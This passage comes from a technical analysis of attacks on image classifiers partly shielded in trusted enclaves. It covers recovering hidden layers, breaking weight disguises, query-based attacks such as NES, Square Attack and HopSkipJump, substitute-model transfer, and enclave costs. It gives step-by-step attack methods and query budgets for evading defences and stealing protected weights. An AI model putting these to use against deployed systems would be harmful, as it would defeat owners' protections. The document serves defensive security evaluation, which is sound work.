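One image might be enough to recover this shield. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and batch normalisation adds a shift, which makes 28 unknowns. The filter is applied at 1,024 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and every positive output gives a linear equation in those unknowns, so the attacker needs 28 positive outputs from sufficiently varied parts of the image. This requires batch normalisation to use its stored averages, as it does in normal inference. If it rescaled each batch by its own statistics, the weights would appear to change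 from one pass to the next.

In the second Pelta paper, the BiT shield is a convolution followed by padding. Both operations are linear, so subtracting one output from another recovers their combined effect. Ending a shield with max-pooling, which Queyrut and colleagues count among the operations an attacker can't invert, would hide which position in each small area held the largest value. But a small enough change to the image usually leaves the largest value in the same position, so differences between outputs would still reveal the filter.

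### Deeper shields

When the enclave contains several non-linear layers, a single matrix no longer holds for all images. The attacker can still measure the Jacobian at a particular image using small perturbations, but must repeat the measurement after each PGD step.

The number of passes depends on how far a pixel's influence spreads. If the shield holds three convolutions with 3 by 3 filters, each pixel affects only a 7 by 7 area of the output. The attacker can change pixels that lie seven apart in the same pass, because their effects don't overlap. To get each pixel's gradient, they multiply the changes in its area by the matching part of the adjoint, add up the results and divide by the step size. With three colours, an image of any size takes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 passes plus a baseline. The table gives the count for different depths, assuming that no layer shrinks the image.

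| Hidden convolutions | Area each pixel affects | Passes per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 by 3 | 28 |
| 3 | 7 by 7 | 148 |
| 5 | 11 by 11 | 364 |
| 10 | 21 by 21 | 1,324 |

Twenty steps of PGD against three hidden convolutions would take 2,960 passes, which is within Auto-PGD's budget of 5,000 in the Pelta tests. Twenty steps against ten hidden convolutions would take 26,480 passes, or about 22 minutes at 20 images a second. Hiding more layers therefore slows the attacker down, but not by much on a device whose owner can run unlimited queries.

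Attention slows this method far more, because each output of an attention layer depends on every patch. Pixels can no longer share a pass, so a single gradient takes 150,529 passes and 20 steps take about 42 hours. Hiding the first attention block of a ViT as well as its first layer would therefore greatly slow an attacker who only measures differences, but the block may not fit in the enclave. In ViT-L/16, one block has about 12.6 million weights, which take up 50 MB at 4 bytes each, while the TrustZone enclave that Pelta is meant for may have only 30 MB. An enclave could load the block in pieces, but this would be slower.

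### Training a stand-in

When measuring the Jacobian is too slow, the attacker can use BPDA and train a differentiable stand-in for the hidden layers. They run many images $x_k$ through the enclave, record the outputs $u_L(x_k)$, and train a network $g_\theta$ to reproduce them:

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \big\| g_\theta(x_k) - u_L(x_k) \big\|^2.$$

During the attack, the adjoint goes backwards through $g_\theta$ instead of the hidden layers.

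The attacker can train the stand-in on unlabelled images, and each one yields a lot of information. For ViT-L/16, the shield outputs 197 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 201,728 numbers per image, while the hidden layers have only about a million weights. At 20 images a second, the attacker collects 72,000 examples in an hour, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in can also have a different architecture from the hidden layers.

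Matching outputs doesn't guarantee matching slopes, and the attack uses the slopes. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. The attacker can guard against this by recording pairs of nearly identical images and training the stand-in to predict the difference between their outputs as well.

The slopes don't have to be very accurate. Athalye and colleagues found that slightly wrong gradients still produce adversarial examples as long as the stand-in and the real layer are similar. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose that the attacker on the two-input model had learned

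$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.3 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which every entry is off by between 20% and 50%. The estimated gradient would be (0.9, −2.9) instead of (1, −3), and PGD would take exactly the same step.

Queyrut and colleagues reply that the attacker has limited time and a limited number of passes. This is somewhat convincing during federated training if rounds are short and the shield is deep. But a model usually changes only a little between rounds, so the attacker can start from the previous round's stand-in rather than from scratch. Queyrut and colleagues also intend the shield to stay in use after training ends, when their reply no longer applies.

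They also reply that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the hidden weights. This prevents the attacker from copying the weights from elsewhere, but training a substitute for the hidden layers doesn't require that knowledge. For the shields they tested, the attacker has to imitate only one or two layers.

They also mention published defences against BPDA and recent work on the limits of trained stand-ins, but they don't test either with Pelta. The stand-in attack hardly matters if the shield is linear, because solving for the matrix takes less work and is exact. Testing that attack is probably the most important experiment for a designer with a deep shield.

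### Starting from public weights

If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can fill the gap with that model's first layers. Queyrut and colleagues did not test this against Pelta. The closest large test is by Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They wanted to know how well partial enclaves protect a model against theft. They assumed an attacker who sees everything outside the enclave, gets only labels from the complete model, and can query it with fewer images than 1% of the training set. The attack works like this:

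1. The attacker infers the model's architecture from the visible part and the outputs.
2. They take a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
3. They overwrite its weights with the victim's wherever those are visible, which leaves public weights only in place of the hidden ones.
4. They train the result on images that the victim has labelled.

Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on one design from each of five kinds of partition, using three image classifiers and four datasets in 12 combinations. The table gives the stolen copies' accuracy on ordinary test images, first as an average multiple of what the attacker achieved against a fully hidden model, then for one of the 12 combinations.

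| Design | What the enclave hides | Average multiple | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 95.91% |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with the convolutions outside in disguise | 4.28 | 91.58% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 93.94% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 87.55% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 89.92% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 92.61% |
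| Full enclave | Everything | 1.00 | 19.88% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures of 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline for existing partial designs, and 4.24 times with no protection. That range leaves out ShadowNet and Serdab, the two designs that did worst in the full results. Serdab is the closest of the five to Pelta, and it hides more layers than Pelta. On ResNet18, hiding the first four layers lowered the thief's accuracy by only 2 points.

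There were exceptions when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two more models. The copy of a ResNet34 behind Serdab reached only 30.88% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.05% with no protection. The multiples also depend on the small query budget. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could label fewer than 500 images, which is why the copy of the fully hidden model was so poor. Someone with the device at home can label far more, which should improve that copy and narrow the gap.

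These figures measure model stealing, not adversarial examples. A copy can classify ordinary photographs well and still have gradients that don't transfer. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer separately by running PGD on the stolen copies with a limit of 0.03 and counting how many of the results fooled the victim. With DarkneTZ's hidden last layer, 95% to 100% did, compared with 4% to 27% when the whole model was hidden. Their transfer figures for Serdab are unusable because all 20 match those in another table, which gives the share of images on which the copy and the victim agree. One of the two columns is presumably a copying error.

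Another of their experiments better shows how hiding the first layers affects transfer. They moved more and more of the model into the enclave, starting from the input, until adversarial examples transferred no better than they did from a copy of a fully hidden model. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, they had to hide the entire model. In the other three, the enclave had to do 56% to 76% of the computation.

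This is strong evidence against relying on a thin shield over a fine-tuned public model. However, matching a full enclave is a demanding target, and a smaller shield may still stop some attacks. The attacker in these tests didn't use the shield's outputs, which would have let them correct the borrowed layers directly.

Zhang and colleagues blame the fact that developers train the whole model on private data before choosing what to hide. By then, the private information has spread through all the layers. Their alternative, TEESlice, fixes the split before training. Pelta's suggested remedy, training the first layers from scratch, deals with a different problem. It leaves the attacker no public weights to reuse, but the attacker can still measure those layers or train a stand-in for them.

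### Disguised weights outside the enclave

All of these attacks start from the adjoint, which the attacker calculates from the weights of the clear layers. If the defender disguises those weights, the attacker has to undo the disguise first. The disguise has to require little computation, or it cancels the benefit of sending work from the enclave to a faster processor. Researchers have broken several disguises of this kind.

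ShadowNet adds a random mask to each convolution filter and shuffles the filters. It uses only about one mask for every five filters, and the shuffled list includes the masks. If the list contains $w_1 + f$, $w_2 + f$ and $f$, subtracting $f$ from $w_1 + f$ leaves $w_1$. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every pair and kept the differences with a small variance, since real weights vary much less than the masks. They then put the filters back in order by matching each one to the most similar filter in a public model, and got more than 95% of the positions right.

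*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that several disguises share. Multiplying a list of weights by a secret number doesn't change its direction, and neither does shuffling whole lists. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way. The paper's attack compares the directions of the disguised weights with those in a public model to work out which list is which. Wang and colleagues tested it on four large language models and five disguises, and report that it recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. They also propose ArrowCloak, a disguise that changes the directions. On an Intel SGX machine, it had 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the enclave.

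Training a model from scratch would leave both of these attacks without the public weights they use for comparison. The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) doesn't need a public model. It targets a system in which the enclave adds noise to intermediate values and shuffles them before sending them to a graphics processor. The enclave must then subtract the noise's effect from the returned result. Calculating that effect is slow, so the enclave stores perhaps ten noise vectors with their effects already calculated and mixes them in random proportions for each query.

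The mixtures look random but lie in only a few directions. If there were a single stored vector, (1, 1, 0), the noise would always be a multiple of it, and subtracting the second value from the first would remove the noise. With ten vectors, the attacker sends in all zeros slightly more than ten times, so that only noise comes out, and uses the outputs to build a filter that cancels it. They then send in vectors with a single 1 and see where the 1 ends up, which reveals the shuffle and therefore the weights. This took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

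Neither of these two papers tests adversarial examples. But once attackers have the weights of the disguised layers, they can compute gradients through those layers as they would through any undisguised layer. Using fresh noise for every query would stop the attack by Saini and colleagues, but in their tests on the same model it raised the wait for the first word of an answer from 3.61 to 187 seconds.

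## Attacks that use only queries or a substitute model

Every attack in the previous section used information from outside the enclave, either the weights of the clear layers or the values that the enclave passes to them. A defender can hide both by running the whole model in the enclave, but anyone who can query the model can still submit images and read the answers. An attacker can use those answers to search for an adversarial example directly, or to train a substitute model and attack that instead.

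The enclave leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it gives no protection against a direct search.

### Measuring the gradient from outside

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. Measuring the loss on both sides of the current value is more accurate than measuring it on one side. Let $g_i$ be the true derivative for pixel value $i$, and $c_i$ the second derivative. For a small step $h$,

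$$\mathcal{L}(x \pm h e_i) = \mathcal{L}(x) \pm h g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 c_i \pm O(h^3).$$

Subtracting the minus version from the plus version cancels the terms in $\mathcal{L}(x)$ and $c_i$, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - h e_i)}{2h} = g_i + O(h^2).$$

A one-sided measurement has a larger error, about $\tfrac{1}{2} h c_i$. For example, the slope of $x^3$ at $x = 1$ is 3. With $h = 0.1$, the one-sided estimate is 3.31 and the two-sided estimate is 3.01.

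The two-sided estimate takes two forward passes per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 passes. Twenty steps of PGD take 122,880, about twice as many as with one-sided measurements. The attack takes about two minutes per image if each pass takes 1 millisecond, and about an hour and 42 minutes if the model runs only 20 passes a second.

An enclave hides the gradient but, unlike the rounding step in the toy classifier, doesn't flatten the loss, so an attacker can still estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. Rounding the scores would hide small changes in them, but the attacker could then change the inputs by larger steps and accept less accurate estimates.

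An early attack called ZOO estimated the gradient pixel by pixel in this way and passed it to the Carlini-Wagner attack. According to *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020), it often succeeded but needed a huge number of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that such methods need on the order of millions of queries for large photographs when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

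### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws $n$ random directions $u_k$, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measures the loss on both sides along each direction:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[\mathcal{L}(x + \sigma u_k) - \mathcal{L}(x - \sigma u_k)\big]\, u_k.$$

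Here $\sigma$ is the step size. For small steps, the bracket is about $2\sigma\,(u_k \cdot g)$, so each direction contributes $(u_k \cdot g)\,u_k$ to the average. Over many random directions, that average approaches the true gradient $g$.

The two-input model from earlier sections shows how this works. At the input (1, 0.5), its score has the gradient (1, −3). An attacker who doesn't know this tries two directions with a step of 0.1:

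| Direction | Score after a step forwards | Score after a step backwards | Difference divided by 0.2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.7 | −0.3 | −2 | (−2, −2) |
| (1, −1) | −0.1 | −0.9 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The average of the two contributions is (1, −3), the true gradient. Two perpendicular directions are enough here because there are only two inputs. With thousands of inputs and perhaps 50 directions, the estimate is rough and gets many individual pixels wrong. It can still be useful, because each contribution points in a direction that raises the score. Using the first row alone, the attacker would lower both inputs, which is the wrong choice for the first input but still raises the score from −0.5 to −0.3.

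SPSA, the gradient-free attack Gomes ran on Feature Scatter, works similarly but sets each entry of a direction to 1 or −1, as in the table.

Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They chose a wrong label at random for each image and ran PGD with the estimated gradients until the model returned that label. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring just one gradient a value at a time would take 536,406 queries at the network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, about 46 times the median for the entire NES attack.

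### Searching without a gradient

If any wrong label will do, the attacker can manage with far fewer queries and no gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full $\varepsilon$.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change in each colour within it to either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.
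3. Run the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks because a filter responds most strongly when all the pixels it covers change together. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at random positions instead of in squares, the average number of queries on one network rose from 73 to 339.

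They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Model | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

The averages and medians cover only successful attacks, but almost all attacks succeeded. The median of 1 query for VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. The perturbation limit is slightly lower than the 0.062 that Queyrut and colleagues allowed on ImageNet, and the averages are far below the 5,000 queries they allowed Auto-PGD. All three networks are convolutional, so the counts may differ for a vision transformer.

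Square Attack also works on some models that mask their gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 2.5 instead of capping the change to each pixel. The classifier's accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD, 36.0% after 100 runs of PGD, and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

The same classifier was much more robust to the perturbations that Mądry and colleagues had trained it to resist. With each pixel's change capped at 0.3, it kept 88.25% accuracy after 50 runs of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries each. Query attacks can get past hidden gradients, but only if there are adversarial examples to find.

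### When the model returns only a label

A designer can make queries less informative by limiting what the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a model that returned only its top label and that label's score. They started from a photograph that already had the wrong label they wanted and gradually moved it towards the original image, using NES to keep the wrong label's score high. The median number of queries rose to 49,624.

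They then removed the score as well. Instead, they made many slightly noisy copies of the image and counted how often the model still returned the wrong label. That share rises and falls much as a score would, so they could use it to estimate a gradient. But measuring each share took many queries, and the median rose to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images.

HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses labels more efficiently by working at the boundary between two classes, where even a tiny step can change the label. The attacker starts with a badly altered image that the model gets wrong and repeats three steps:

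1. Move towards the original image by binary search until the label is about to change back. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. Take $B$ tiny steps in random directions $u_b$ and record $\phi = 1$ if the label is wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it is right. The average below estimates the direction of the gradient:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$

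3. Move in that direction, further into the region where the label is wrong. This leaves room for the next binary search to end closer to the original.

In the two-input model, the score is exactly zero at (1.125, 0.375), so this point is on the boundary. The attacker sees only whether a step makes the score positive, which changes the label:

| Direction | Label changes? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
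| (1, 1) | No | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | Yes | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | No | (0, −1) |

The contributions add up to (1, −3), which happens to be the exact gradient. Random directions usually give only an approximation. The attacker learns the gradient's direction but not its size, which PGD doesn't need.

Unlike the earlier Boundary attack, HopSkipJump also uses the steps that restore the correct label. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary attack on defended digit classifiers given the same number of queries.

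### Query budgets on a device the attacker owns

The table converts the query counts above into time for one image, assuming that the device classifies 20 images a second.

| Attack | What the model returns | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided differences with 20 PGD steps, CIFAR-10 | Scores | 122,880 | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| NES, chosen wrong label, ImageNet | Scores | 11,550 | 10 minutes |
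| NES, chosen wrong label, ImageNet | Top label and its score | 49,624 | 41 minutes |
| NES, chosen wrong label, ImageNet | Top label | 2.7 million | 38 hours |
| Square Attack, any wrong label, ResNet-50 | Scores | 73 | 4 seconds |

The table isn't a fair ranking of these attacks because they have different goals, and forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any wrong label. But even the slowest attack takes less than two days on a device that nobody else monitors.

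An online service can make the same number of queries expensive. Ilyas and colleagues cite a service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 images after the first 2,500, so a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and that a service might treat many similar images sent in a short time as fraud. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over several accounts.

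Google's limit works out to 30 images a second, which is faster than the phone assumed here. The main advantage of a local copy is therefore that queries are free and no one else sees them, rather than speed. The victim copy receives only the finished image, after the search is over.

An enclave could enforce a query limit if its designers built one in. Suppose a plant-recognition app allowed 200 images a day. The median NES attack would take 58 days with full scores and 37 years with only the top label. But Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries for ResNet-50, less than half of one day's allowance. An attacker with several phones could also divide the work among them.

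A query limit is harder to apply to a camera that classifies video, since normal use at 20 frames a second already produces 1.7 million images a day. Consecutive frames also look nearly the same, so it would be hard to distinguish an attack from ordinary footage by checking for similar queries.

### Training a substitute

A direct search has to start again for every image. Training a substitute takes many queries, but the attacker can then compute as many adversarial examples as they like without running the target.

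Papernot and colleagues, whose substitute attack got past masked gradients, needed only the target's labels. Their training loop is as follows:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that fits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Ask the target to label every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled set.
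5. Add an altered copy of each image, then go back to step 3.

To make the altered copy, the attacker uses the Jacobian of the substitute, $J_F$. If the target gave image $x$ the label $y$, the new image is

$$x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[y]\big),$$

where $J_F(x)[y]$ is the gradient of the substitute's output for class $y$, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most of the tests. The new images therefore lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps it learn where the target's class boundaries are. When Papernot and colleagues picked new points by adding random noise, the substitutes did not learn.

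The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. After the first few rounds, the attacker can slow this growth by adding altered copies of only a random sample of the images. If the attacker samples 400 images per round from the fourth round on, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Papernot and colleagues tried the method on digit classifiers that three companies had trained for them and hosted online, without knowing the models' architecture or weights. They made the adversarial examples using FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, which produces a visible perturbation. For Amazon and Google, the table shows the results for substitutes based on logistic regression.

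| Target | Starting images | Queries | Adversarial examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 test images | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 test images | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | 100 test images | 2,000 | 97.72% |

The substitute for MetaMind classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a substitute can classify poorly and still be good enough for an attack. Amazon's figure is less impressive because its model was itself a logistic regression, which is easy to imitate and to fool. A limit of 200 images a day would delay the 800-query attacks by only four days.

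Attackers can train a better substitute if they see the target's scores as well as its labels. Hashemi and colleagues trained a substitute to reproduce the target's logits on images with various amounts of random noise. A little noise rarely changes the label, which may be why random points didn't help Papernot and colleagues. But it always changes the logits slightly, and those changes show which directions reduce the target's confidence in the correct label.

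Hashemi and colleagues tested the benefit of training the substitute on noisy images by attacking an undefended digit classifier. The adversarial perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.57 when they trained the substitute with noise, and 3.10 when they trained it on the same images without noise. A Carlini-Wagner attack with full access to the target needed perturbations of length 1.25. The noisy training set contained 210,000 images, which would take about three hours to label at 20 images a second.

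### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example transfers if the substitute's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the victim's. Let $g_s$ be the substitute's gradient and $g_v$ the victim's. An FGSM step on the substitute changes the victim's loss by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{v,i} \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2p - 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values, $m$ is the average size of the victim's gradient values, and $p$ is the share of pixel values for which the two gradients have the same sign. The approximation assumes that the signs agree as often for large gradient values as for small ones.

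If $p$ is 50%, the step has no effect on the loss on average. At 100%, it raises the loss as much as an attack on the victim itself. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 0.031$, that increase is about 95 times $m$. At 60%, the loss still rises by 19 times $m$, so a substitute can be wrong about 40% of the pixels and still produce a damaging perturbation. Papernot and colleagues also found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with the targets'.

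Several things can bring the two gradients into line:

- **A similar architecture.** Papernot and colleagues attacked one digit classifier with nine substitutes at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The substitute with the target's own architecture did best, fooling it 75.74% of the time, while the others managed between 43.48% and 65.95%. Removing all the convolutional layers hurt most. The paper calls the effect of architecture limited, but a range of 32 points is substantial.
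- **Similar training.** In the tests by Mądry and colleagues, a network trained on adversarial examples was much more vulnerable to a second network trained the same way than to one trained only on ordinary images.
- **Several substitutes.** Each model has its own peculiarities, and combining models averages some of them out. If three substitutes each agree with the victim on 60% of signs and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. That raises the effect from 19 to 28 times $m$. Real substitutes make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

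Hashemi and colleagues' attack on thermometer encoding produced smaller perturbations when it used several substitute models. The average perturbation was between 3.45 and 3.54 with one substitute, depending on which of four they used, and 2.79 with all four together.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The attack then succeeds only if the victim model makes the same mistake as the substitute.

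Recent methods have made adversarial examples transfer much better between models. In the 2026 tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, examples made with OPS on a convolutional network fooled a vision transformer about nine times in ten, though the perturbation limit was generous. The two models were trained independently, and the attacker sent the transformer no queries while making the examples. If the results carry over to a phone app, an attacker with a well-chosen public model could fool the app most of the time, even if it kept its whole model in an enclave and strictly limited queries.

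### Features intercepted between two parts of a model

An attacker who can see values from inside the target can train a better substitute. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) measured the improvement for models split in two, with the first layers on a small device and the rest on a server. The attacker intercepts the intermediate values, or features, that the device sends to the server, but doesn't know the weights of either part.

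In one of the study's scenarios, the first part of the model runs in an enclave, and the attacker gets the features through a side channel too slow to leak all the weights. In another, the attacker is a paying user of the service who is allowed to see the features.

The features arrive as a single list of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out the shape of the original grid. Neighbouring positions in a grid tend to rise and fall together, which leaves a repeating pattern in the correlations between entries of the list. The spacing of that pattern gives the grid's width. With 512 intercepted lists, this method found the right width in every case the researchers tried.

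They then trained a substitute $g$ to match the features as well as the final output of the target $f$. If $f_e$ and $g_e$ are the first parts of the two models, the loss for an image is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\| f_e(x) - g_e(x) \|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}.$$

The second term compares the substitute's output with the target's scores if the attacker has them, or else with the target's predicted labels. If the attacker sees no output from the target, the term uses the images' true labels instead. Because the two models may have different architectures, extra layers convert the substitute's features to the target's shape.

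The substitute was a VGG16 network, and the targets were CIFAR-10 versions of VGG16, ResNet56 and MobileNetV2, all convolutional. The researchers trained the substitute on 5,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and kept the rest for testing attacks.

The simplest test ran 20 steps of PGD on the substitute with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and submitted the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The paper's main result is that intercepting the features raised the success rate from 61% to 96%. The gain depended on the target and on which outputs the attacker could see, ranging from 27 points when the attacker saw no outputs to 51 points against ResNet56.

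The researchers also tried GFCS, an attack that takes search directions from a substitute's gradient and queries the target to see which work. They allowed 100 queries and a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.0, less than the 1.72 that the usual CIFAR-10 limit permits. Against ResNet56, the success rate rose from 69% to 96% when they trained the substitute on both features and scores. The table gives the exact figures and results for other ways of training the substitute.

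| Outputs used to train the substitute | Success without features | Success with features |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 69.6% | 96.7% |
| Labels | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| None | 67.4% | 95.7% |

Successful attacks with the substitute trained on scores averaged 25.2 queries without the features and 10.8 with them. The success rates are all multiples of 1/92, so the researchers probably tested about 92 images. With so few images, differences of two or three points between rows mean little, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be due to chance.

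Features were more useful than outputs for training a substitute. A substitute trained on features but no outputs reached 95.7%, while one trained on scores but no features reached 69.6%. Returning only a label would therefore do little to stop an attacker from training a good substitute if the features are still visible.

Matching features to the wrong layer can also weaken the attack. When the researchers matched features from deep in the target to a very early layer of the substitute, the adversarial examples transferred worse than those from a substitute trained without features. An attacker who doesn't know where the target is split can train several versions of the substitute and keep the one that classifies ordinary images best, since more accurate substitutes also produced examples that transferred better in these tests.

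An attacker facing Pelta is in a stronger position than the attacker in this study. They can read the shield's output without intercepting anything, they already know its shape and where the model is split, and they need to imitate only the shielded layers rather than the whole model. The study did not test Pelta or any vision transformer, so its percentages are not predictions for a shielded ViT. It does show that visible features help even an attacker who has none of the target's weights.

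Moving the rest of the model into the enclave would deny the attacker those features. Attacks without them had lower but still high success rates in these tests: 61% of the PGD examples fooled the target, and GFCS succeeded on 69.6% of images with at most 100 queries each.

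## What enclaves cost and where they leak

The usual obstacles to running a whole model in an enclave are memory and speed.

### Memory and speed

Arm TrustZone requires the device maker to divide memory between the normal and secure worlds in advance. Most apps run in the normal world, so it gets most of the memory. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, NDSS 2025) and *AttestLLM* (2025) both put the secure world's share at typically 10 to 32 MB, which is far too small for many large transformers.

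Some models designed for phones are small enough to fit in an enclave without being split. Moon and colleagues calculated the peak memory that several of them need for weights and intermediate values combined. SSD-MobileNetV1, which detects objects in images, needed about 19 MB, and the larger SSD-InceptionV2 needed about 55 MB. SSD-MobileNetV1 might therefore fit in a 32 MB enclave but not in a 10 MB one. A designer should measure this peak before deciding to split a model, because a small one may not need it.

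Even a model that fits in the secure world runs slowly there, because the secure world usually has no access to the graphics processor or the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up neural networks. The model has to run on the ordinary processor instead. *TEESlice* reports a slowdown of up to 50 times for a whole model, and *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports an average of 112 times for large language models.

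Switching between the two worlds also takes time, because the processor has to save and clear its state, then load another. A design that sends some layers to a fast processor outside the enclave may switch at nearly every layer. Moon and colleagues measured a simulated version of ShadowNet, which disguises the weights it sends out, on a small image classifier. Their figures imply that splitting the work between the worlds made inference take about 1.5 times as long as with no protection, and that disguising the data raised this to 4.4 times.

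Pelta enters the enclave only once for each image it classifies, and the layers it hides there do little of the computation, so it should be much faster than either approach. It does have to copy data across the enclave boundary, and for ViT-L/16 the enclave's output is about 0.8 MB per image.

A slow enclave also slows down an attacker who relies on queries. If a phone classifies 20 images a second without protection, a 50-fold slowdown reduces that to one image every 2.5 seconds. The median NES attack with scores would then take 8 hours instead of 10 minutes, and the label-only version 78 days instead of 38 hours. But Square Attack's average of 73 queries for ResNet-50 would take only 3 minutes. Waiting 2.5 seconds per image might be acceptable in an app that identifies plants, but not in a car.

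### Extra work in federated training

In federated training, the server has to send the enclaves new encrypted weights every round. This adds little data. ViT-L/16 has about 1 million hidden weights, which take up 4 MB, while the whole model takes up roughly 1.2 GB. Checking the enclaves and managing their keys is more of a burden. If each enclave has its own key, a server with 1,000 clients has to encrypt 4 GB per round, compared with 4 MB if all the enclaves share one key. Sharing a key gives up little secrecy, since every enclave holds the same weights, but the server would have to replace the key to exclude one client. These figures are calculated from the size of the model, because the Pelta experiments did not measure network traffic.

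The enclave also has to send back updates to its own weights. For the ViT shield, let $p_j$ be patch $j$ of the image and $\delta_j$ the part of the adjoint for that patch, both written as rows. The parameter gradient for the hidden matrix $E$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E} = \sum_j p_j^{\top} \delta_j.$$

The client has the image and can calculate the adjoint, so it can compute this gradient without the enclave. Encrypting the update therefore hides nothing from the client, but it stops anyone else on the network from using the update to reconstruct training images. In a deeper shield, the gradients of the inner layers depend on hidden weights and have to be kept from the client too.

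Between rounds, the enclave can seal its weights, meaning it encrypts them with a key that never leaves the enclave and keeps them in the device's ordinary storage.

Training on batches of images takes more memory than classifying one at a time. With 32 images, the ViT shield's inputs take up 19 MB and its outputs 26 MB, together already too much for a 30 MB enclave. The enclave can process the images one by one and add up their parameter gradients, but it then has to switch worlds more often.

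### Hiding the whole model at lower cost

Several recent systems try to give an attacker no more than a fully enclosed model would, without running every layer in a slow enclave. Four of them take quite different approaches:

| System | What the enclave does | Protection claimed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | Runs small private parts of the model | Same as a full enclave that returns only labels | A tenth of the computation of other partial designs |
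| AegisGuard | Runs the add-on layers that matter most for theft | Theft no easier than with a full enclave | 2 to 3 times faster than earlier partial designs, with a quarter of the enclave memory |
| Amulet | Disguises inputs and restores outputs | Nothing beyond what queries reveal | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected time |
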